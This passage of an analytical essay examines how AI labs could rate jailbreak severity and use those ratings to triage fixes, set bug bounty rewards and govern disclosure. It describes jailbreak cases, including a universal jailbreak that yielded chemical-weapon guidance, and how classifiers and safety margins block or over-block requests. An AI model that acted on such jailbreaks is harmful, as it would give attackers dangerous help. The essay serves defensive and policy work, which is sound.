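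The framework is therefore better at giving consistent scores than at measuring how much harm a jailbreak could do. Labs could still use its method of measuring breadth by agreeing on a fixed set of tasks and reporting how many of them a jailbreak gets a model to perform.

Converting 0DIN scores into CJS levels, or the reverse, would be a mistake. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted software flaws into categories using CVSS and three other rating systems. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa between CVSS and each of the other systems was between -0.01 and 0.01. This doesn't show that any of the systems is wrong, because they measure different things. But if two labs used different scales, their "high" ratings could have little in common.

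### Rough levels and worked examples

Labs may not need exact agreement, though. If one lab rates a jailbreak medium and another rates it high, they still agree that it is neither trivial nor an emergency. Most participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues knew that CVSS scores were inconsistent but still found the system useful, partly because it helped them explain severity to customers.

A trial of rough levels need not be large. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to a Google system that lets AI agents pay for things. They sorted the threats into severity bands using the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which is related to CVSS and comes from the software security non-profit OWASP, and then tested whether eight independent experts would reproduce the bands. The Forum's members could do the same with jailbreaks, though they would need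 a good mix of severities. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the high band in any version of the system, and with a mix like that, raters who tend to choose the lower bands could often agree because of that tendency alone.

Worked examples could make ratings more consistent, and Anthropic has published several hypothetical and historical ones with their scores. Raters would need to consult them while rating. Although CVSS has 29 worked examples, many participants in the 2023 study still misrated the Chrome and Acrobat flaws.

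Jailbreak examples also go out of date faster than CVSS ones, as the Log4Shell ratings show. Each example would need a date and a list of the tools attackers had at the time, and someone would have to revise the example when those tools improved.

Written reasons would help outside researchers challenge a rating. If a lab says only that a jailbreak is CJS-1, a researcher who thinks it is CJS-3 has few specifics to dispute. If the lab also names the tools it compared, the tasks it tried and the number of attempts it needed, the researcher can repeat the comparison and point to the step that seems wrong. The two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* disagreed mostly where a project described a security measure but had no file for them to inspect. This suggests that raters should ask for logs and working code as well as a description.

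Some cases will remain ambiguous even with good evidence. The same framework gives them the lower score, which is the cautious choice when the score measures how strong a defence is. For a jailbreak, the higher score is the cautious choice, but a lab that always chose it would spend more time on minor jailbreaks.

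## How could a rating change what a lab fixes first?

A lab that receives jailbreak reports faster than its engineers can handle them has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It will probably never clear the backlog. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A severity rating would help labs rank the reports, but they also need to know which jailbreaks attackers are likely to use and how much work each fix would take.

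### How the four labs handle a report now

Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms. At the end of June it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic checked Amazon's report against at least eight other models and spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon, the government and others.

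Anthropic plans to let the severity level guide its response, and has promised to act in the worst cases as soon as it confirms the severity. But neither its June announcement nor the July draft sets a deadline for responding at any level or for confirming the severity. In June, Anthropic and the government were still arguing about severity after the model had gone offline, so waiting for confirmation could delay action.

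OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of ordinary software flaws within three business days under its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for such flaws. The policy excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to unnamed "dedicated channels". The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March 2026 also excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms. Its safety and security bounty teams triage the reports and can pass them to each other. An attack that hijacks someone's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The launch announcement includes no severity scale or response times.

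In its private biology programme, OpenAI uses a more definite test, checking whether a universal jailbreak can defeat a challenge it set in advance. This makes success easier to judge, but it doesn't help OpenAI compare a biological jailbreak with a cyber one.

Microsoft's Security Response Center triages reports about AI systems. Microsoft's severity scale covers security flaws in these systems, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make a model do something unintended. Microsoft rates such an attack critical if it can steal another user's data without that user clicking anything, and important, one step lower, if the user has to click.

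Most jailbreaks fall outside this scale. If someone gets a Microsoft chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, Microsoft treats it as a content issue, which is either in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". To decide, Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information is already available, which is close to asking about capability gain. A shared rating could therefore build on questions Microsoft already asks. In an earlier post on jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) instead tied severity to the guardrail that the jailbreak bypassed. Microsoft promises no response times in its severity classification.

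Google DeepMind's handling of reported jailbreaks is much less clear. In August 2026 Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Taken literally, this means Google DeepMind had no such route, let alone a severity scale or a deadline. But Microsoft invites reports about safety and societal harm, so the claim seems too strong for Microsoft and could be for Google as well.

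The four labs' safety frameworks help them decide when a model needs extra safeguards, but not how fast to repair a safeguard that someone has broken. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists all four labs among twelve companies that have published such a framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises organisations to match their response staff and procedures to the number and severity of the incidents they expect, and to test in advance how they would escalate a serious one. It sets no deadlines. It came out in May, six months before the Forum had a rating that members could use to compare the severity of jailbreaks.

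### What a fix costs

Labs can respond to a jailbreak in several ways, and most of them cost legitimate users something.

| Response | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Cuts off people the lab has caught using the jailbreak | They may open new accounts, and the jailbreak still works for everyone else |
| Update a classifier | Blocks requests that resemble the reported technique | Takes engineers' time and blocks some legitimate requests |
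| Widen the safety margin | Blocks more borderline requests, including some that use techniques nobody has reported | Blocks many more legitimate requests |
| Retrain the model | Teaches the model itself to refuse | Takes longer and can change other behaviour, so the lab has to test the model again |
| Restrict access | Keeps a model or capability for approved users | Everyone else loses it, and the lab has to check who qualifies |
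| Withdraw the model | Stops all use through the lab | Every customer loses it |

The trade-off is clearest in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic widens the margin by requiring requests to look even safer before the classifiers let them through.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, so the classifiers block a large fraction of security work that Anthropic considers low-risk. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. The classifiers also block professional penetration testing, and Anthropic expects this to continue until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

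A stricter classifier setting can block many more legitimate requests while stopping only a few more harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests about cybersecurity, and 1,000 of them are harmful. At the first setting, the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, so it misses 50 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99% of the harmful requests but blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, so it misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones. The stricter setting blocks about 1,000 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops.

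Blocking legitimate requests to stop more harmful ones might be worthwhile if the harmful ones would have helped someone attack a power grid. If they would only have turned up flaws that free scanners also find, the lab has inconvenienced thousands of people for almost no benefit. A severity rating could therefore help a lab decide how much legitimate work it is willing to block, as well as how soon to act.

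Users still get an answer from Opus 4.8 when the classifiers block a request. This happened when Resilient Cyber's commentator asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

A wide margin also creates more jailbreaks to report, because when a lab blocks more harmless requests, there are more ways to get past its classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. At the end of June, Anthropic thought that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was minor in this way. A rater using the July draft could give many of them a CJS-0, and the lab could leave them unfixed. If Anthropic and the government had agreed to rate Amazon's technique CJS-0, Anthropic might not have needed the new classifier that now interrupts programmers more often.

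### Why the most severe jailbreak may not come first

Software security teams have found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS score works badly. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. Attackers may use a milder flaw every day while never using a severe one.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses this by estimating the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features and draws on security companies' data about real attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation that prioritises repairs using EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with one-eighth of the repair work it would need using CVSS.

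When deciding which jailbreak to fix first, a lab should consider how likely each one is to be used as well as how much harm it would do. Suppose a high-severity jailbreak would do three times as much harm as a medium one if attackers used it, but the chance that anyone uses it in the next month is 5%, compared with 60% for the medium one. Counting the medium jailbreak's harm as 1, the expected harm is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for the high-severity jailbreak and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for the medium one. The lab should fix the medium one first if both fixes take about the same amount of work.

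EPSS can't supply these percentages, because it covers only flaws that have CVE numbers, and OpenAI's policy, for one, doesn't provide them for jailbreaks. But if people can use a lab's model only through servers that the lab or its partners run, the lab can search the logs for signs of the technique. A company whose software runs on its customers' own computers usually can't see who is attacking those customers.

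Labs would have to be careful when combining a CJS level with an estimate of how likely a jailbreak is to be used. The July draft already gives a jailbreak fewer points if the technique is secret, so multiplying the level by a low chance of use would count the secrecy twice. If the Forum left discoverability out of the first version, labs could rate severity and estimate likelihood separately, as security teams do with CVSS and EPSS.

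Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) helps an analyst choose an action instead of calculating a score. The analyst answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. A decision tree then turns the answers into an action, such as waiting for the next routine update or fixing the flaw at once. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has switched from repair rules based on CVSS to SSVC, according to Resilient Cyber, though the data needed to answer the questions is often incomplete.

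A lab could do something similar by combining the severity level with whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. The table below illustrates this using levels from the July draft, with invented responses and deadlines.

| Level | No sign that attackers are using it | Attackers are using it |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0, informational | Record the report | Record the report |
| CJS-1, low | Include it in the next routine classifier update | Suspend the accounts and include it in the next routine update |
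| CJS-2, medium | Train a classifier to block it within a month | Suspend the accounts and train a classifier within three days |
| CJS-3, high | Train a classifier within two weeks | Suspend the accounts, widen the safety margin the same day, and train a classifier within three days |
| CJS-4, critical | Widen the safety margin the same day and train a classifier within three days | Restrict access or withdraw the model within hours |

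Suppose a lab receives two reports on the same day. The first is from a trusted tester who has found a technique that gets a model to write working attacks on several kinds of office software. She has told only the lab, which rates the jailbreak CJS-3. The lab finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used the technique, so it has two weeks to train a classifier.

The second technique is on a public forum. With it, the model finds common flaws in online shops slightly faster than free tools do, so the lab rates it CJS-2, or medium. The lab's logs show 300 accounts using it on shops that they don't seem to own. The lab suspends the accounts and has three days to train a classifier, so it works on this jailbreak before the first one, which it rated high.

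On Thursday, several unfamiliar accounts start using the first technique. The lab suspends them the same day and widens its safety margin for requests about office software, so people who test such software for a living get more refusals. The lab can narrow the margin again once it has a classifier that recognises the technique itself.

A table like this depends on how hard the lab looks for attackers. A simple search of the logs may miss someone who rewords the technique, and a lab that wants to avoid an expensive response has little reason to search again. The lab could reduce this problem by recording what it searched for and repeating the search on a schedule.

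### When the facts change

The second column also matters because a leak can raise a rating too little. Under the invented limits from the previous section, a leak that takes discoverability from 0 to its maximum would raise the jailbreak by one level. That may not be enough, because a leak could increase the number of people who know the technique from two to 20,000. A lab would be wise to check its logs after any leak, whatever the new level is.

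Better public tools can lower a jailbreak's rating, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. The lab can then move the jailbreak down its list, and it may also be able to stop blocking some requests. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, defenders benefit when Fable 5 can find and fix it too. If a lab doesn't rescore the jailbreak, it could keep refusing legitimate work to protect against a danger that no longer depends on its model.

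Anthropic doesn't fully explain how this fits with the rule that a level can't fall below its initial score. The Log4Shell example suggests that the rule applies within a single assessment, and a later assessment starts again with the tools available at the time. If the rule applied permanently, old jailbreaks would keep their levels long after they had stopped mattering.

Labs also have more reason to lower a rating than to raise it, since a lower rating means less work and fewer customer complaints, while a higher one means an urgent fix. A lab that rescored only when it chose to would probably lower more ratings than it raised. It could instead commit to rescoring after certain events, such as a leak or the release of a stronger public model. To keep the work manageable, it could record which tools it used for each comparison and rescore only the jailbreaks whose ratings a new tool might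 change.

Jailbreaks with no near-term fix are harder to prioritize. The July draft lets raters raise the severity level of these jailbreaks, which makes sense as a warning. But if engineers worked from the highest level down, they might spend months on one of them while ten jailbreaks that they could fix within a week remained open.

The lab can still reduce the harm while it looks for a fix. It can watch for the technique and suspend accounts that use it, or limit the affected capability to approved users. In 2024, Microsoft advised organisations that use AI to assume that any model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage. A company could, for example, stop its AI agent from changing customer records without a person's approval.

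If those measures aren't enough, the lab's executives should decide whether to restrict or withdraw the model for months, since that decision affects every customer. Meanwhile, the engineers can keep working on the medium-severity jailbreaks they know how to fix.

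## Could ratings decide what a bug bounty pays?

A severity rating could help a lab decide how much to pay people who report jailbreaks, as well as which jailbreaks to fix first. Many software bug bounties already pay by severity. None of the four labs appears to have said that it will use the Forum's ratings this way, and the July draft doesn't mention payment. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, mainly universal ones that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

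### What the labs pay for now

Anthropic runs two programmes for jailbreaks, and OpenAI runs one. The table compares their main terms, as Gleave and the labs describe them.

| | Anthropic, cyber | Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks accepted | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set challenge |
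| Who can take part | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| Top reward | None | $25,000 in the round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $50,000 |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes | Yes |

Gleave thinks Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure. After the government's order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic had a strong reason to show it could handle cyber reports well. But Gleave says the company has also argued that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate programme paid well. By that reasoning, Anthropic is taking a risk by not paying for cyber jailbreaks.

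Rewards for universal jailbreaks have gone up. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early round and up to $25,000 in the later one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing programme in July and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required entrants to get the model to answer five biology questions with a single prompt, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Only the first person to manage this could win the full reward, though OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success.

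OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn, but it excludes jailbreaks. In 2023, OpenAI explained a similar exclusion by saying that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The 2026 programme keeps a version of this test, since OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm if it can take discrete steps to fix it.

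Google also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, according to Gleave, and asks users to report them through its products. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave disagrees, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The Fable 5 episode partly supports Gleave's view, since within three weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, although it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests.

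Microsoft would have to start rating the severity of most jailbreaks before it could pay for them on that basis.

The labs have released few figures on what their jailbreak bounties achieve. The most detailed come from a 2025 challenge that Anthropic ran with HackerOne on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model as they tried to get past its safeguards on eight levels. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to do so with several different ones.

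Four teams passed all eight levels and earned $55,000 between them, according to HackerOne. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks. The two advertised prizes add up to $30,000, so the remaining $25,000 presumably went to the other two teams. Anthropic therefore had to judge how close a jailbreak came to being universal, even in a contest with fixed levels.

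### How severity could set the price

In a typical software bounty, the security team rates the flaw and picks a reward from the range for that rating, often paying more for a clear report. Suppose the online pharmacy pays $1,000 for a medium flaw and $4,000 for a high one. The researcher who found the exposed prescriptions gets $1,000, because an attacker would need an account to see them, which makes the flaw medium. If the flaw worked without an account, it would be rated high and she would get $4,000.

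OpenAI pays for ordinary software flaws according to their severity. It raised its rewards in November 2026, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The bonuses go to researchers who write high-quality reports or report flaws regularly.

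0DIN already does something similar for AI models. Its *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* bases rewards on severity, impact and the quality of the report. Rewards in its *Program Scope* range from $500 to $15,000, and the top reward is for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A jailbreak that bypasses a model's guardrails earns only $500 to $1,000, so 0DIN can pay at most twice as much for a very dangerous one as for a minor one.

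A lab that wanted payments to reflect harm would need a much wider range of rewards. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, the lab could triple the reward at each step. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Level | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0, informational | Nothing | Finds only flaws that free scanners also find |
| CJS-1, low | $2,000 | The printer jailbreak, as scored by the stricter rater |
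| CJS-2, medium | $6,000 | The printer jailbreak, as first scored by the lab |
| CJS-3, high | $18,000 | The printer jailbreak, once the lab sees that one flaw is critical |
| CJS-4, critical | $54,000 | Gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack on the first try |

A table like this could let labs accept reports of jailbreaks they now exclude. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty rules out jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or give information easy to find with a search engine. A lab that paid by severity could pay nothing for such reports and still pay for serious ones. It would have to read far more reports, though, and a rating wouldn't make the jailbreaks easier to fix.

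Small disagreements about a rating would also lead to large differences in payment. The same printer jailbreak could earn $2,000, $6,000 or $18,000, depending on its rating. Labs could reduce these jumps by letting the payment ranges overlap, so that a strong CJS-2 earned as much as a weak CJS-3.

The cost to a lab would depend heavily on how good its safeguards were. In the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave also reports research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If a lab paid $54,000 for each of 100 universal jailbreaks, it would owe $5.4 million. It could instead pay once for each class of jailbreak that a single fix would block, but researchers would then argue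 about where one class ends and the next begins.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for universal jailbreaks, also made the two models that held up in FAR.AI's tests. The bounties may have helped the labs find weaknesses. But a large reward is also easier to offer when few people can claim it. A lab with weak safeguards might therefore want to fix the easy jailbreaks before it offers rewards as large.

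### What researchers would have a reason to do

Bounties already pay more for broader jailbreaks. In its 2025 biology bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 for a set of prompts that did so together. A researcher with a narrow jailbreak may therefore keep it to herself while she tries to make it broader.

Suppose she has a CJS-2 jailbreak worth $6,000, and there is a 50% chance that another month of work would turn it into a CJS-3 worth $18,000. If she waits, the lab won't know about the jailbreak during that month unless someone else reports it, in which case she gets nothing. If nobody else does, she can expect 0.5 × $18,000 + 0.5 × $6,000 = $12,000. Ignoring the value of her time, waiting pays better if the chance of someone else reporting it first is below 50%.

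The lab could pay her $6,000 now and the other $12,000 if she later shows that the jailbreak is broader. OpenAI did something similar when it raised its software rewards. It paid researchers the difference on any bounty from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new rates.

Discoverability creates a worse incentive, because a secret technique scores lower than a public one. All else equal, a researcher who spends months finding a jailbreak and tells only the lab could earn less than someone who copies one from a public forum. She could raise her reward by posting the technique anonymously before she reports it. Under the invented limits used earlier, the leak would raise the jailbreak's rating by one level and triple her pay.

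A lab should therefore ignore discoverability when setting the reward, even if it uses the score to decide how quickly to act. If the Forum dropped discoverability from the first version, that version may suit bounties better than the July draft.

Basing pay on ease of weaponization could also encourage researchers to build attack tools. If the researcher wrote a program to automate the printer jailbreak's many attempts, the jailbreak might reach a higher level. The program would help the lab's engineers reproduce the problem, but it would also be more useful to criminals if it leaked. Labs could score ease on the technique alone and pay a separate, smaller bonus for clear instructions.

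Capability gain is harder for researchers to judge because they may not know what they have found. Someone good at prompting might get a model to explain a step in making a toxin but be unable to tell whether the explanation is right. To prove it would help an expert, she would need to consult one, and she might have to show that person dangerous material. She might also push the model for more detail than the lab needs, because a complete answer would earn more than a partial one.

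OpenAI's biology bounty largely avoids this problem. OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so participants don't have to work out which answers would matter to a specialist. Labs could set similar challenges for cyber jailbreaks, such as finding a planted flaw in a test program. A fixed challenge can miss dangers the lab didn't think of, so labs would still need a way to reward unexpected findings. For those, the researcher could supply the technique and a sample of the output, and the lab could pay experts to assess the capability gain. Gleave proposes a similar role for outside specialists.

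The baseline could also change before the lab scores a report. Suppose a researcher reports the printer jailbreak on 1 March, when it is worth $6,000, and on 1 April someone releases a free scanner that finds all the same flaws. If the lab scores the report on 15 April using the tools available that day, the capability gain is zero and she gets nothing. The delay saves the lab money, even though her work was just as useful as if the lab had scored it in March.

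A fair programme would compare the jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the report. The lab could record the main scanners and models when it acknowledges the report, before it knows the final score. It could still use the April baseline to decide how urgent the fix is. A software bounty based on CVSS doesn't have this problem, because a new scanner doesn't change a flaw's score.

### When the lab sets its own price

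A lab that both scores and pays for jailbreaks has a reason to score them low. With the invented rewards, rating a jailbreak CJS-2 instead of CJS-3 saves the lab $12,000. That is a lot for an independent researcher but very little for a large AI developer. The lab probably cares more about its reputation. Gleave points out that developers like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. If an outside fund paid the rewards, the lab would no longer save money by scoring low, but it would still have a reputation to protect.

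The zero rule makes the conflict worse, because a researcher whose jailbreak scores zero for capability gain gets nothing. By Anthropic's comparison, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably have earned nothing. Anthropic may well have been right, but it chose the models, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. Researchers would have more reason to trust a zero if the lab publicly explained it.

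Those reasons would help most if researchers could also appeal. Gleave mentions complaints on the forum Hacker News that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their work. He wants labs to publish their scoring rules and let an independent expert review disputed scores. A lab's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the lab would include those decisions in published statistics. A lab could still overrule an expert occasionally, but the statistics would show if it did so often.

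Appeals also cost money, so a full review makes little sense if the expert charges $3,000 and the reward is $2,000. A lab could let researchers appeal any score of zero through a quick check of the tools it used, and keep full reviews for disputes about the higher levels. It could also pay the undisputed part of the reward immediately, so that researchers who need the money don't have to accept a low score.

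Labs could go further and let an outside body score jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that developers set up bounties for AI flaws and that a central organisation coordinate and triage reports. It presents a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. Gleave's proposed organisation would also score jailbreaks against a common standard and pay researchers from a fund that the labs finance.

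How labs finance such a fund would affect its independence. If each lab paid for its own jailbreaks, it would still save money whenever the scorers chose a lower level. A fixed annual fee would avoid this, but labs with strong safeguards might object to paying for other labs' jailbreaks. The fee could depend on how many people use a lab's models, which does not depend on how any one report is scored.

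## Could ratings settle when a jailbreak may be published?

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak outside a bounty program has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. For ordinary software flaws, coordinated disclosure sets a publication date. The labs have not agreed on one for jailbreaks, and none of the four appears to have said it will use the Forum's ratings to set one. A rating could help, because more dangerous techniques need more careful handling.

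### Where to report a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets several labs' models to help with a chemical weapon. She isn't in any bounty programme. If she posts the technique online, criminals could use it before the labs block it, so she looks for a private way to report it.

Anthropic and OpenAI take such jailbreaks only from accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbidding them to talk about what they find. Anthropic's cyber programme requires no NDA and lets people report the same jailbreak to other developers and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic. But the programme covers only hacking, so she can't use it.

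At Google she can press the thumbs-down button under an answer and label the answer unsafe. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, tried this with Gleave for their August 2026 essay. Google sent no acknowledgement and gave them no way to track the report. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, where it warns that submitting the form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Both routes let her report a particular answer but not explain the method that produced it.

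At Microsoft she could at least reach a security team, though it would probably treat her jailbreak as an unrated content issue.

An address for reports is little help if nobody replies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, at the email address its bounty programme gives for problems with its models. The report included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic response. This was one report to a company outside the four labs, but it was serious enough to deserve an answer.

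Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to approach people they knew inside labs to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do. Even with such contacts, the labs make the final decision on severity and timing.

According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers never report the flaws they find in AI systems, and others report a flaw to one developer but not to the rest whose models share it.

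### What the rules forbid

A researcher may break the rules just by finding a jailbreak. Labs' usage policies forbid seeking harmful answers, and a lab that sees her doing so can't easily tell her from an attacker. It might close her account before she finishes her report.

Many software companies offer safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because labs often exclude them from the security programmes that include it. Longpre and Appel offer legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and a checklist for researchers.

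A lab can't use a severity rating to decide who gets this protection. A researcher doesn't know how severe a jailbreak is until she has tested it, and by then she has broken the usage policy. The lab would do better to look at her conduct, such as whether she stopped testing once she had enough evidence and kept the dangerous answers private.

Joining a bounty would give her permission to test, but she would have to accept its NDA. Anthropic's bounty programme covering weapons of mass destruction forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it. OpenAI's terms are similarly broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither agreement clearly allows a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

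Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and read Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June, asks why anyone would "ever sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong", especially when the organisation may not pay. A Hacker News commenter wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty was very much in their area of interest but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Two comments don't show how many skilled people NDAs deter, and only the labs know how many apply.

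### Why labs want secrecy

The terms quoted in the essay give OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules but not the reasons for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept one good reason for such rules, that attackers could use a jailbreak published before the lab has fixed it. They think the NDAs restrict much more than this reason justifies and mostly protect the labs' reputations.

The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is the hardest part to defend. A lab could argue that a fix often stops one version of a technique but not close variants, so attackers could still learn from the old prompts. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but not hiding that someone had found a universal jailbreak or how long the lab took to fix it.

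If Google is right that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a 90-day deadline could pass long before Google had a fix. But it could still accept and acknowledge the report.

Anthropic shares the security community's usual view that when researchers disclose ordinary software flaws responsibly, "defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain". The argument is weaker for jailbreaks. Thousands of companies have to install the fix for a flaw in a popular program, so they all need to know about it, but a lab can fix a jailbreak for everyone at once if the model runs on its servers, and customers can do little with the exact prompts. Other developers can still use the prompts to test their own models, and customers may want to know how often a lab's safeguards fail.

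Labs may also fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also point to OpenAI, which testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI and later retreated from that position. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any lab has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. If the fear is real, ratings could make it worse, because a dated document in which a lab calls a jailbreak critical would be much more useful to a plaintiff than an unanswered email.

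### Proposals for reporting and publishing

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the lab has a fix or a set period has passed. The agreements would also let researchers tell governments and any other lab whose models the jailbreak affects. They also want labs to accept jailbreak reports all year, covering biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, instead of opening a bounty on one product for a month or two.

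In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse. After passing an identity check, a researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would then observe an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy that gives the labs time to fix the problem. Afterwards the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish under her own name. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

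Longpre and Appel had proposed something similar in March 2025, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised flaw reports to everyone affected. Their proposal covers a wider range of problems, including bad mental health advice and sexual images of people who didn't consent to them. Capability gain is of little use for judging how urgent most of these are, so such a centre would need other measures.

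Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the need is pressing. They point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, though it was one of the two models whose safeguards held in the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. These cases show that attackers want jailbreaks and that even strong safeguards can fail, but they don't show that a better reporting system would have stopped any of the attacks, since nobody knows whether a well-meaning researcher had found the same techniques first.

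The essay also cites the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. That grade covers much more than jailbreak reports, so it adds little to the case. Barton-Cooper's unanswered email and the wording of the NDAs are better evidence.

### How software researchers use deadlines

In software, a deadline for fixing flaws protects the public from a company that would rather leave them unfixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix each one. If the maker misses the deadline, the team can publish the flaw. The maker knows this in advance, so it has a strong reason to finish the fix.

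A coordinator helps when a flaw affects many companies. Suppose the online pharmacy's flaw is in shop software that 200 other websites also use. The researcher can't negotiate with all of them, and if one announces the flaw early, the others are exposed. She can report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It contacts the companies, helps them agree on a fix, and publishes an advisory when the embargo ends. Its default embargo has traditionally been 45 days.

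Researchers and companies fought for years before settling on this compromise, and it still sometimes fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn companies against making legal threats or breaking promises to people who report flaws, citing a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

CERT/CC may start to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws as well. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. The labs don't have to take part, and the project is still at an early stage.

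### What a rating could decide

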